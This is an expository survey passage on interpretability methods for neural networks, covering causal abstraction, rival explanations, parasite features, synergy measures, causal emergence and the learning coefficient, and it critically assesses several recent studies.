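The choice of which maps to allow creates what has been called the non-linear representation dilemma. A researcher who allows only linear maps may miss variables that the network encodes non-linearly, and there is growing evidence that networks encode some variables this way. If she allows any map, she learns nothing from a perfect score. Unrestricted causal abstraction defines its variables exactly and predicts what interventions will do, but it cannot distinguish a trained network from a random one.

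### Can a rock run a program?

Philosophers have argued about a very similar problem since at least the 1980s. In 1988, Hilary Putnam claimed to prove that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. If this were true, a rock would run any program the mind might run, so having a mind could not consist in running the right program.

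Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, explains the argument with an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so one can divide seven minutes of its existence into seven distinct states, s1 to s7. If we define A as "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and B as "s2, s4 or s6", the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the automaton requires.

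Chalmers objected that this matches only what happened on one occasion. To implement the automaton, the rock would have to move to B whenever it was in A, however it had got there. It would also have to follow the automaton's rules for states it never entered. Interchange interventions similarly test what a neural network would do in situations that do not arise on their own.

But Chalmers showed that this demand is easy to meet. Suppose an object contains a clock, which steps reliably through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. With the dial at 1, the clock's successive states can stand for one run of the automaton. With the dial at 2, they can stand for a run that starts from a state the first run never reached, and so on until the runs cover every state. Under this mapping, the object obeys all the automaton's rules, including those for states it never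 enters. The same construction works for any automaton without inputs.

Chalmers concluded that implementation needed a stricter definition. Geiger and colleagues describe his solution as using automata whose states have several components. The physical system must divide into suitable parts, and the causal relations among the parts must match those among the components. However, an alignment map can redefine what counts as a part, which restores much of the freedom that this requirement removes. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) identifies the same freedom, to define states however one likes, as the trick behind Putnam's argument that one can map even the full set of "what if" relations.

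An obvious reply to Putnam is that "s1, s3, s5 or s7" is not a natural state. Chalmers did not pursue this reply because he saw no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could support it, and whether something has a mind should be an objective matter. Interpretability researchers can be less strict because they want an explanation that helps them predict and repair a network. This gives them a practical reason to reject a map that is really a lookup table, even if nobody can say exactly which maps count as natural.

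### Counting the explanations of one network

Rival explanations can also arise without elaborate maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched in two ways for explanations of a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network is small enough that they could check a very large number of candidates.

The search that started with circuits found 85 subnetworks that compute XOR perfectly by themselves. The neurons of each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. The search that started with algorithms took two different formulas for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could stand for the intermediate steps. It found 159 placements with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, including at least one for each formula.

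When the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-based search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-based one. No network had exactly one circuit-based explanation. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they propose the same algorithm in different places, so a circuit with one harmless extra neuron counts as a rival. XOR also has only four inputs, apart from some added noise, so there are few chances to catch a wrong explanation. Networks that had to compute up to four logic gates at once had fewer explanations, which is consistent with harder tasks ruling more of them out. Still, two different formulas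 fit one network perfectly, however the explanations are counted. Choosing the simplest circuit did not single out one explanation in these experiments.

One response is that uniqueness does not matter as long as an explanation lets people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues point out that Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions for every possible experiment. The comparison supports this response only partly, because two explanations of a network may make the same predictions for every intervention tried so far and differ on the next. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter requirement, under which an explanation must also justify leaving out components.

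Research on modular addition provides an older example of different algorithms producing the same behaviour. The circuit Nanda and colleagues described adds angles. On a clock face with 12 hours, 9 is at 270° and 7 is at 210°, which add up to 480°, the same direction as 120°, or 4 o'clock. Zhong and colleagues named this algorithm the Clock and reported in 2023 that some networks use another, which they called the Pizza. It takes the point halfway between the two numbers, which here lies in the direction of 240°, and works out the answer from that. Doubling 240° also gives 480°. Small changes to a network's settings or starting weights could determine which algorithm it learned, and some networks seemed to run several in parallel.

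The Pizza algorithm has a weakness that makes it possible to tell the two apart. The midpoint is

½(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The factor cos(w(a − b)/2) is zero when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, like 1 and 7 on a clock face. Their midpoint is then at the centre and gives no direction, so the network has to rely on other values of w. The strength of a Pizza network's answer at a given w therefore depends on a − b, unlike a Clock network's. This case shows that different networks can produce the same behaviour with different algorithms, and that examining a network's internals can settle which one it uses. The conflict between Chughtai et al. and Stander et al. over a single model is more troubling, because both groups had already examined its internals.

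### What each restriction on the map gives up

Many researchers allow only linear maps, and usually only rotations. This excludes the lookup table in the proof by Sutter and colleagues, but it makes every result depend on the hypothesis that networks encode variables linearly. If a network encodes a variable nonlinearly, a researcher may wrongly conclude that the network doesn't compute it.

Linear maps can also make a false explanation look true. Suppose the output of the adding network is h1 = a + b + c, and h2 = a + b − c has no influence on it. The network may have added all three digits in one step. Yet replacing S using the map above changes h1 to 12, as the hypothesis predicts, and the prediction also holds for every other pair of inputs. If the unused neuron contained b + c − a instead, the same map would seem to show that the network first forms b + c. Apart from scale and sign,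 this map only rotates the axes by 45 degrees. Geiger and colleagues give a similar example with logic gates, in which a circuit that computes its final answer in one step translates exactly into one that combines two intermediate results.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues found the same problem in language models (*Parasite Features*, 2026). A parasite feature links a direction that distinguishes inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. For example, a model may have one direction that separates "man" from "woman" and another that makes the next verb singular or plural. English verbs do not agree with gender, but a map can link the two directions, so that inserting activity from a sentence about a woman makes a plural verb more likely. The researchers trained such a map on Pythia-1B. It added only a linear transformation of two dimensions to a rotation, so it was barely more flexible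 than a rotation alone.

Parasite features can also support hypotheses more plausible than a model making verbs agree with gender. To calculate 27 + 64 = 91, people carry a one from the units to the tens, whereas 18 + 11 = 29 requires no carrying. If Llama 3.1 8B has a variable for carrying, replacing its value in the first sum with its value from the second should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not reliably produce this effect, but the slightly more flexible map could.

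The model does not seem to need this variable. Ablating the two dimensions reduced its accuracy on such sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while ablating random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1% on average. Self-repair could have hidden some of the damage, as the paper acknowledges. But the arrangement of the activity is further evidence that the model does not use the variable, because sums with and without carrying differed along one direction while the answer changed along a perpendicular one. By contrast, in subject-verb number agreement, which is a genuine case, unaltered sentences already lay in the region that produces their own verb form.

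Researchers disagree somewhat about how much such geometry proves. Makelov and colleagues had earlier described interventions that exploit a direction with no effect on the output, and called the results illusions. Wu and colleagues replied that using such a direction is not a fault in itself, because a genuine representation may lie partly along it. *Parasite Features* therefore bases its objection on the fact that the two directions are not causally connected when the model runs normally. This standard is reasonable, but the paper admits that it is hard to define.

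One can also compare maps of increasing complexity. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, an eight-layer map achieved nearly 100% accuracy at every stage of training, even though the model only began to learn the name task at around step 3,000. Linear maps came close to 100% only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's ability at the task. This pattern is more informative than any single score. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to weigh accuracy against complexity, and earlier researchers who trained classifiers to read information from activations never resolved the same issue. If one sets a limit on complexity, whether the network counts as computing the algorithm depends partly on that choice.

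Testing maps on unfamiliar inputs is a more direct check for memorisation. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its IIA was low. Geiger and colleagues also argue that questions about which maps to allow are best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction. The new inputs have to differ systematically from the training inputs, as the names did, because the maps that scored over 80% on random networks also did so on unseen examples of the same kind. This makes an explanation relative to a range of inputs, and a strict test might reject a real mechanism that works only within a narrow range.

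Comparing a map's scores on the trained and untrained networks turns a claim about what the network computes into a claim about what training changed, which researchers often want to know. The comparison may miss a parasite feature, though, because training may have created both directions that the feature links.

For parasite features, a better control is an algorithm that the network almost certainly does not follow, such as one that makes English verbs agree in gender. If the same type of map fits this algorithm as well as it fits the proposed one, a good fit is weak evidence for either. Researchers must know beforehand which algorithms are implausible. This is easy for English verbs, but researchers have little idea what the network might be doing in many of the tasks they most want to explain.

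## Can synergy measure how far a network exceeds its parts?

To use causal abstraction, a researcher has to propose an algorithm before she can test it. Information theory seems to require no guess about what the network computes. She records the activity of several components and what follows, then calculates synergy, which is the information about what follows that the components reveal together but none reveals alone. Synergy would measure how far the whole exceeds the sum of its parts.

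### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event with probability p has an entropy of

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

Mutual information is the amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another,

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X),

where H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X. If X and Y are independent, the mutual information is 0.

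Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, divides what two sources, X1 and X2, reveal about a target, Y. Unique information is available from only one source, redundant information from each source by itself, and synergistic information only from both together. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021), in *Greater than the parts*, give the example of our eyes. We can still see colours with either eye closed, so that information is redundant, but the depth we perceive by combining two views is synergistic. The parts must add up as follows:

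I(X1; Y) = Red + Un1,

I(X2; Y) = Red + Un2,

I(X1, X2; Y) = Red + Un1 + Un2 + Syn.

These are three equations with four unknowns, so researchers need a further rule. A common choice is the minimum-mutual-information (MMI) rule, which sets the redundancy to the smaller of I(X1; Y) and I(X2; Y). It assumes that the less informative source provides no information about Y that the other doesn't. The table applies the rule to two independent fair bits, with all values in bits.

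| Target Y | Each source alone | Both sources | Redundancy | Unique to each | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR (1 if exactly one bit is 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND (1 if both bits are 1) | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Copy (the pair itself) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For XOR, knowing one input bit doesn't reduce uncertainty about the output, but knowing both determines it. For AND, the output is 1 a quarter of the time, so its entropy is H(¼) = 0.811 bits. If X1 is 0, the output must be 0, and if X1 is 1, one bit of uncertainty remains. That leaves 0.5 bits on average, so X1 provides 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits of information about the output, and so does X2.

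The copy is a problem. Its target just lists the two bits and combines nothing, yet the rule gives 1 bit of synergy.

### The same amount is not the same information

Harder, Salge and Polani, in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012), used the copy to criticise Williams and Beer's original rule, I_min, which also finds 1 bit of redundancy in it. The two sources reveal the same amount of information, 1 bit each, but X1 reveals the first half of the target and X2 the second. If a rule overstates the redundancy by 1 bit, the equations lower each source's unique information by 1 bit and raise the synergy by 1 bit.

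The two bits together reveal whether they are equal, which neither reveals alone, and one could defend the result on that basis. But the same is true of any two independent facts, such as whether it rained in Lima and whether a coin landed heads, so a measure that counts this as synergy cannot show that a network has combined anything.

One repair is to require that the redundancy in a copy equal the mutual information between the sources, which is 0 for independent bits. According to *On extractable shared information* (2017), this requirement conflicts with Williams and Beer's other axioms for three or more sources, unless some of the parts may be negative. Negative parts are hard to interpret. For example, *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) mentions a measure that assigns XOR a redundancy of −0.585 bits, even though neither input alone reveals anything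 about the output. The paper also proves that other sets of seemingly reasonable requirements cannot all be satisfied at once.

The disagreement has limits, at least for two sources. It follows from the equations that

Syn − Red = I(X1, X2; Y) − I(X1; Y) − I(X2; Y),

whatever rule one uses. The right-hand side is the net synergy, which researchers can calculate without choosing a rule. Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026), in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, show that if no part may be negative, the synergy is at least as large as the net synergy, and the MMI rule always gives the largest value possible. The synergy of XOR is then 1 bit under every rule. For AND it lies between 0.189 and 0.5 bits, and for the copy between 0 and 1. So a positive net synergy guarantees some synergy, while for the copy its existence depends entirely on the rule.

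A net synergy of zero does not prove that synergy is absent, because redundancy can cancel it. Suppose X1 consists of the bits s and a, X2 consists of s and b, and the target consists of s and the XOR of a and b. Each source alone provides 1 bit about the target, and together they provide 2, as in the copy. But here the MMI rule gives the right answer, since s is redundant and the XOR is synergistic. No rule that uses only these three amounts of information can be right about both cases.

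### Units that merely persist

Researchers often apply the decomposition to a system that changes over time, with two units' present states as the sources and their joint next state as the target. Suppose each unit holds an independent random bit that never changes. The next state is then a copy of the present one, so the MMI rule gives 1 bit of synergy even though neither unit affects the other.

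A finer method, integrated information decomposition (ΦID), also divides the target. It has 16 parts, each defined by how the units carry information now and how they carry it later. For example, *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (2021) describes Red→Red as redundant information in the past of both units that is also in the future of both, and Syn→Syn is synergy that persists.

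This does not solve the problem. Under the MMI rule, Red→Red is the smallest amount that either unit reveals about either unit's next state. It is 0 here, because neither unit reveals anything about the other. The remaining equations then give a Syn→Syn of 2 bits. The synergy of 1 bit from the simpler method reappears as a sum with negative terms:

(Syn→Syn) + (Syn→Red) + (Syn→Un1) + (Syn→Un2) = 2 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 1.

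The same calculation works for any two independent units. If their current states carry m1 and m2 bits of information about their respective futures, Syn→Syn is twice the smaller of m1 and m2. Two units can therefore score high on synergy and zero on redundancy because each is steady and independent of the other.

### Information about an output and its use

Synergy may be little help in identifying a mechanism, even when its value is undisputed. A network that does addition modulo 12 has 3.58 bits of synergy between its two inputs, because one number alone gives no information about the answer, but the two together determine it. The value is the same whether the network adds angles or has memorised the whole table, because the synergy between the inputs comes from the task.

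Researchers can look for synergy between internal components instead, but the result depends on the components they choose. In the XOR network described earlier, the first hidden unit's count of active inputs is enough to determine the output. The hidden units therefore have no synergy under any rule without negative parts, even though the network gives a wrong answer without the second unit. Mutual information measures what an ideal observer could work out from a component's activity, which may be more than the next layer can use.

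Mediano and colleagues accept that synergy depends on how one divides a system into parts. XOR has one bit of synergy when the sources are X1 and X2, but that bit becomes unique information when the sources are X1 and "X1 XOR X2". They consider this dependence, which Wimsatt's conditions share, a feature of the theory.

Synergy can also come from plain addition. Barrett, in *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing* (2014), studied a variable that adds two signals and random noise. When the signals are independent and as strong as the noise, each reveals 0.292 bits about the sum and together they reveal 0.792, so the net synergy is 0.208 bits. This happens because someone who knows only one signal has to treat the other as noise. Two heads in a transformer can likewise have synergy with respect to a token's score even if their contributions just add up.

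### A criterion for emergence

To make "emergence" testable, Riedl and Rosas (2026) propose in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about task-relevant outcomes, and they recommend three tests. They apply this criterion to attention heads, groups of AI agents and people working with AI, and complain that researchers in these areas use "synergy" too loosely for anyone to compare or dispute their claims.

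1. Emergence capacity. For each pair of components, researchers calculate the synergy of the present states about the pair's joint future, and then usually take the median over all pairs. They do not have to say what the emergent feature is. Mediano and colleagues report a theorem that, under fairly general assumptions, a system has some emergent feature if and only if it has synergy of this kind.
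2. Unique information. Researchers propose a feature V of the whole system, such as the centre of a flock of birds, and ask whether it predicts anything about the system's future that no individual part predicts. V depends entirely on the parts, so it cannot reveal more than all of them together. It can still reveal more than any one of them.
3. The practical criterion. Researchers compare how well V predicts its own future with how well the parts predict it:

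Ψ = I(V now; V later) − Σ I(X_k now; V later),

where the sum runs over all the parts X_k. A positive Ψ is supposed to indicate synergy. Researchers can calculate it for large systems because it never involves more than one part at a time, and it needs no rule for redundancy.

A few small systems show how Ψ behaves. The parity of a group of bits is whether the number of ones is odd or even.

| System | V | V's information about its future | Sum over the parts | Ψ |
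|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two bits redrawn at random at each step so that their parity stays the same | Parity | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two independent bits that never change | The pair | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Two independent bits that never change | Parity | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Three copies of one bit that never changes | That bit | 1 | 3 | −2 |

The criterion is meant for cases like the redrawn bits, where the pair's parity persists although neither bit does. But two unchanging bits get the same score if the researcher chooses parity as V. Riedl and Rosas warn that when the sum over the parts is zero, a positive Ψ reflects the choice of V and not synergy. By that reasoning, the redrawn bits' positive Ψ would not show synergy either, since their sum is also zero. Net synergy does distinguish the two systems, because the present bits have 1 bit of net synergy about their joint future if they are redrawn and none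 if they never change.

In the last row, Ψ is negative because the formula subtracts the same bit three times. Riedl and Rosas therefore treat a negative Ψ as inconclusive. They also recommend comparing the result with shuffled data.

They acknowledge that their theory does not determine the parts, the target, the time lag or the redundancy rule. In an appendix, they calculate the synergy of AND with a different measure, the most that a signal could reveal about the output without revealing anything about either input by itself. This gives 0.311 bits, whereas the MMI rule gives 0.5. Two groups can apply the criterion in the same way only after they agree on all these choices. Riedl and Rosas's reporting checklist includes a second redundancy measure that could give a different result from the first.

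Riedl and Rosas also answer four objections. The first is that simpler measures such as mutual information are enough. They reply that these measures mix up different kinds of information, and that the decomposition can clarify what a simple measure captures without replacing it. They give a similar answer to supporters of O-information, which measures the balance between redundancy and synergy. The third objection is that other frameworks, including causal abstraction, already study interactions among many parts. Riedl and Rosas consider these frameworks complementary because none of them distinguishes redundant from synergistic interactions with respect to a target. The last objection is that heads, agents and human–AI teams are different phenomena. They agree that the mechanisms differ and leave it to experiments to show whether the comparison is useful.

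The first reply concedes a lot, because if the decomposition is mainly a vocabulary for interpreting other measurements, the precision of a claim about emergence has to come from those measurements. The proposal does lead to some definite predictions, however. For example, Riedl and Rosas predict that a network's hidden activity will change from mostly redundant to mostly synergistic during grokking, the late jump in its accuracy on unseen examples. They would consider the idea falsified if the balance drifted smoothly along with accuracy on the training data.

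Synergy alone does not seem to make a system successful. In an experiment by Riedl, groups of ten language-model agents proposed numbers that had to add up to a hidden target, and learned only whether their total was too high or too low. Synergy and redundancy together predicted how well a group performed, but neither did so alone. The experiment covers only models working together, and Riedl and Rosas rely on another study for the inside of a network.

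### A synergistic core in language models

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) looked for synergy between attention heads in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. They also studied a DeepSeek model made up partly of "experts", sub-networks that the model switches on as needed, and treated each expert as a unit. Their procedure had four steps.

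1. They gave each model 60 short prompts, ranging from grammar corrections to creative writing, and had it generate 100 tokens in response to each.
2. At every token, they recorded the norm, or length, of each head's output vector. This gave one series of 100 numbers per head and prompt.
3. For every pair of heads, they calculated Syn→Syn and Red→Red and averaged the results over the prompts.
4. They averaged each head's values over all its partners, ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtracted one rank from the other. A head in 90th place for synergy and 20th for redundancy, counting from the lowest, would score 70.

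In all the models, the heads or experts with the highest scores were concentrated in the middle layers, while the early and late layers were mostly redundant. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call the middle region a synergistic core. In saved versions of Pythia-1B from different stages of training, the pattern was absent at the start and appeared gradually, so the architecture alone does not produce it.

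The researchers also treated the heads as a network linked by their synergy or redundancy. The synergy network had shorter routes between heads overall, whereas the redundancy network divided more clearly into clusters. Luppi and colleagues had found the same contrast in the human brain, where the synergistic regions include some that neuroscientists associate with a global workspace. (Whether language models have such a workspace is a separate question.)

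The researchers then removed heads in order of their scores, starting with the most synergistic. This changed the models' next-token probabilities more than removing heads in random order. They also added random noise to the weights of a quarter of the heads and measured accuracy on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Accuracy fell most when the noise affected the most synergistic heads and least when it affected the most redundant ones. This is what one would expect if redundant heads can replace one another.

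Finally, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B further while updating only the most synergistic half of its heads, the most redundant half or a random half. With reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, updating the synergistic half worked best, with an effect size of about 1.4 compared with the random half and 5.0 compared with the redundant half. With supervised training on worked examples, the choice of heads made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning promotes generalisation, which depends on synergy, while supervised training promotes memorisation.

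### Does the core consist of interacting heads?

The interventions are good evidence that the ranking picks out heads that matter, but weaker evidence that those heads matter because of synergy. The high-scoring heads are mostly in the middle layers, while the random heads came from the whole model, so the results might only show that damaging the middle layers does more harm than damaging other layers. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues do not describe a comparison with random heads from the same layers.

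The measure may also give high scores to heads that are independent of each other. Riedl and Rosas report that the study used the MMI rule, although its methods section gives the formula for I_min, which has the same problem with copies. Under the MMI rule, two heads score highly if each head's norm changes slowly from token to token and neither norm follows the other. The core could consist of such heads, and the redundant periphery could consist of heads whose norms rise and fall together. The core's absence before training doesn't rule this out, because training could change how steady the heads are as well as how they interact. The resemblance to the brain doesn't rule it out either, since Luppi and colleagues used the same kind of measure.

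A simple check would be to pair one head's series from one prompt with another head's series from a different prompt. Each head would stay as steady as before, but the two could not have interacted. If the middle layers still ranked highest, the ranking would not be measuring interaction.

The norm also leaves out most of what a head does. One head could write "Mary" into the residual stream and another "John" with identical norms. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call the norm a simplification and note that they did not analyse the MLP layers. The target in their calculation is the future norms of the same two heads, not the model's answer, so the study does not directly test Riedl and Rosas's criterion, which requires synergistic information about task outcomes.

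Analysing pairs keeps the calculation manageable, because the full decomposition becomes intractable at about six variables, but it misses synergy that appears only in larger groups. For example, if an output is the parity of three random bits, any two of the bits give no information about it. Ranking heads doesn't measure how much synergy a model has, because some heads will always come first, even in a model with hardly any synergy. The Pythia result therefore shows only where the highest-ranked heads are at each stage.

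The fine-tuning result comes from one model, with five runs for each choice of heads. An effect size here is the difference between two averages divided by the typical variation between runs, so an effect of 5.0 could be a small gain in accuracy if the runs were very similar. For the effect of 1.4, a standard approximation gives a margin of error of about 1.4 in either direction. The researchers also reported the best of several saved versions of each run, chosen using the same benchmark, which favours the method whose scores fluctuate most. The two training methods used different data, so the difference between their results may not be due to the methods.

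Rosas co-wrote both the study and the paper that proposes the criterion, so they are not independent evidence for each other. No other group appears to have tested the synergistic core yet. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) comes from an independent group, but it studies the reasoning that models write out, not their components. It estimates how much of a step's information about the final answer was already available from earlier steps, using a redundancy measure other than MMI. On a dataset with annotated repetitions, its index was over 10 percentage points more accurate at identifying redundant steps than the methods it was compared with. The study of heads has no comparable set of correct answers to check its results against.

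### Using synergy to choose experiments

At present, synergy is most useful for deciding which components to study together. Instead of norms, a researcher could record how much each head adds to the correct token's score, and use the model's final answer as the target. She could then calculate net synergy for pairs of heads without relying on a disputed rule. Mediano and colleagues point out that such results from passive recordings generally support only predictions. A causal interpretation requires data from interventions. Effective information, another measure of whole systems, is based on such data.

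She could then ablate the heads that stand out, separately and together, to see whether they interact. If two heads have synergy but no interaction, their contributions may simply add up, as in Barrett's example. If they do interact, she can look for the mechanism. She should also test pairs with low synergy, because a dormant backup that always writes zero carries no information and so has no synergy with the component it backs up.

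## Can a few quantities for the whole network stand in for its details?

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel uses effective information to argue that a coarse description can be a better causal model than a detailed one. If he is right, a few well-chosen quantities might replace a network's weights and activations without losing anything important. Researchers have already estimated one candidate, the learning coefficient from statistics, in trained transformers.

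### When the coarse description is more informative

To calculate effective information (EI), a researcher sets a system to each of its possible states equally often and observes which state follows. EI is the mutual information between the state she sets and the next one,

EI = H(next state) − average H(next state | state she set).

It is high if each state reliably leads to a different successor. It is zero if all states lead to the same successor, or if the next state is random regardless of the current state.

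*When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) describes systems in which grouping states raises effective information (EI). For example, a system might have four states, where A, B and C each lead to A, B or C with equal probability, and D always leads to D.

1. The researcher sets each state a quarter of the time. Each state then also follows a quarter of the time, so the next state has an entropy of 2 bits.
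2. After A, B or C, three successors are equally likely, which leaves log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits of uncertainty. After D there is none. The average is ¾ × 1.585 = 1.189 bits.
3. The EI is 2 − 1.189 = 0.811 bits.
4. She now groups A, B and C into one state, X, and sets X and D equally often. X always leads to X and D to D, so the EI is 1 bit.

Hoel calls such a gain causal emergence. With more states in the random group, the detailed description does even worse (0.54 bits for eight states in total), while the grouped one still gives 1 bit. He explains the gain by writing EI as a product,

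EI = log₂ n × effectiveness,

where n is the number of states. Effectiveness is the determinism of the system (how well each state predicts the next) minus its degeneracy (how much different states converge on the same successors). Grouping the four states into two halves log₂ n, but effectiveness rises from 0.41 to 1.

This matters for neural networks because their calculations contain no noise, so grouping could not make them more deterministic. It could still reduce degeneracy, since many patterns of activity lead to the same output. Hoel gives the example of six deterministic logic gates, where grouping the states raises the EI from 2.43 to 3 bits.

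### What does the gain mean?

In the four-state example, grouping also changes how often the researcher sets each state. She sets D a quarter of the time in the detailed description and half the time in the grouped one. If she set D half the time and A, B and C a sixth of the time each, the detailed description would give 1 bit as well. Hoel compares a good grouping to a code that uses more of a communication channel's capacity, which is the most information the channel can carry when the sender chooses the best inputs. The researcher can therefore use the grouped description to see which interventions are worth distinguishing, but grouping gives D no influence it lacked before.

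Critics object that setting every state equally often is a choice, and that the gain may depend on it. Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal Emergence Is Widespread Across Measures of Causation*, defend the choice by comparing it to randomisation in an experiment. If we weighted a light switch's positions by how often people use them, the switch's power over the bulb would depend on people's habits. They admit that uniform interventions can be absurd. Suppose your plant dies because a friend did not water it. The Queen of England did not water it either, and a uniform distribution gives the possibility that she waters it the same weight as the possibility that your friend does. They therefore compared three distributions (uniform, observed, and limited to states similar to the current one) across a dozen measures of causation. All the measures showed causal emergence in some cases, and the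 choice of distribution generally made no difference.

*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) replaces EI as the basis of the theory with measures of how sufficient and how necessary a cause is for its effect. For whole systems, Hoel can use effectiveness without multiplying it by log₂ n. He also credits each level of description with the gain it adds, instead of choosing a single best level. In the four-state system, merging A with B raises effectiveness from 0.41 to 0.58, a gain of 0.17, and merging C with them raises it to 1, a gain of 0.42. Hoel calls the entropy of the distribution of gains across levels "emergent complexity", which is highest when the gains are spread evenly over many levels.

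The new measure finds emergence where the old one did not. Suppose eight states form two blocks of four, and each state leads to a random state in its own block.

| Description | Bits to name a state | EI | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four states | 2 | 0.811 | 0.41 |
| The same system as X and D | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Eight states | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| The same system as two blocks | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the eight-state system, the EI is 1 bit in both descriptions, because setting each state equally often also sets each block half the time. Effectiveness still triples, since naming a block takes 1 bit and naming a state takes 3. Hoel reports that the new measure also shows a gain in such a system when he uses the observed distribution of states at both levels. This answers the objection about uniform interventions, but it also shows that the measure is higher for a description that leaves out distinctions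 that don't affect what happens next.

Other critics argue that the result is neither causal nor emergent in any strong sense. They say grouping changes how much an experimenter learns from an intervention, but not how the system works. In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, the theoretical computer scientist Aaronson recalls telling a journalist that an essay by Hoel contained hardly anything that "the world's most orthodox reductionist would disagree with". He agrees that people need higher levels of abstraction to make predictions and tell useful causal stories.

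Hoel replies that prediction is different from causation. One could predict a thermostat's reading from the position and speed of every particle in the room, but the reading requires a particular temperature, not that exact arrangement, since many others would produce the same reading. He accepts that a macro level can be fully reducible to the micro level, and claims only that its causal relationships can be stronger. Varley and Hoel (2021), in *Emergence as the conversion of information*, also concede that nobody has proved EI to be the unique measure of causation. Comolatti and Hoel go further, saying that whether a gain means more causal work, more information or a better explanation depends on the measure used. That leaves the philosophical charge largely unanswered, though a better explanation would be enough for interpretability.

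Calculating the gain for a large network is the bigger problem. Hoel's listed applications include cellular automata, brain scans and gene networks, as well as trained neural networks as tools for detecting causal emergence. Four states can be grouped in 15 ways and eight in 4,140, and ten neurons that are each on or off have 1,024 states. Hoel suggests shortcuts that avoid searching through every grouping. But a language model's activations are continuous, so a researcher would also have to decide how finely to divide them and over what range to vary them. If she intervened uniformly, she would mostly create patterns of activity that no text produces, which is the difficulty Rushing and Nanda raised about ablation.

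### Levels that predict themselves

A simpler requirement is that a coarse description should predict its own future as well as the details do. In work on computational closure, Rosas and colleagues looked in 2024 for levels of this kind, such as a computer's software, which one can describe without mentioning the hardware. If X is the detailed state and Z the coarse one, the requirement is that

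I(Z now; Z next) = I(X now; Z next).

This is the screening-off condition for emergence, stated in terms of information. In the four-state system, grouping A, B and C into X satisfies it, because which of the three states the system is in makes no difference to the prediction. Grouping A with B and C with D does not satisfy it, because the system moves from the second group to the first with probability ⅔ if it is in C and never if it is in D, so knowing the exact state improves the prediction.

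Hoel objects that closure shows only that a description is valid. Putting all the states into a single group also satisfies the equation, because the system is certain to remain in that group, but that description is useless.

In neural networks, closure can be trivial even if the groups are not. Suppose a researcher groups each layer's possible states by the answer they eventually lead to. The group at one layer then perfectly predicts the group at the next. Every network without noise has such a grouping, even one with random weights, so closure alone cannot show that a network has learned an algorithm. As with alignment maps, researchers have to restrict which groupings they allow.

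### How precisely must training set the weights?

The learning coefficient describes a network's weights rather than its states. It comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed. Training tries to reduce the loss, a number that measures how bad a network's predictions are. Around a trained solution, some changes to the weights increase the loss sharply and others hardly affect it. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the solution's, then for small ε

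V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ,

apart from a possible logarithmic factor. Here c is a constant and λ is the learning coefficient.

Suppose a network has one weight, w, and its loss is w². The loss is at most ε when w lies between −ε^½ and ε^½, a range of width 2ε^½, so λ is ½. If the loss is w⁴, the width is 2ε^¼ and λ is ¼. The second loss is flatter near zero, so the range of good weights shrinks more slowly as ε falls.

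| Loss | Volume of good weights | λ | Volume left when ε falls to a sixteenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 2ε^½ | ½ | A quarter |
| w⁴ | 2ε^¼ | ¼ | A half |
| w₁² + w₂² | πε | 1 | A sixteenth |

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) in effect defines the coefficient as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time ε halves. A low coefficient therefore indicates a simple solution that needs few precise weights.

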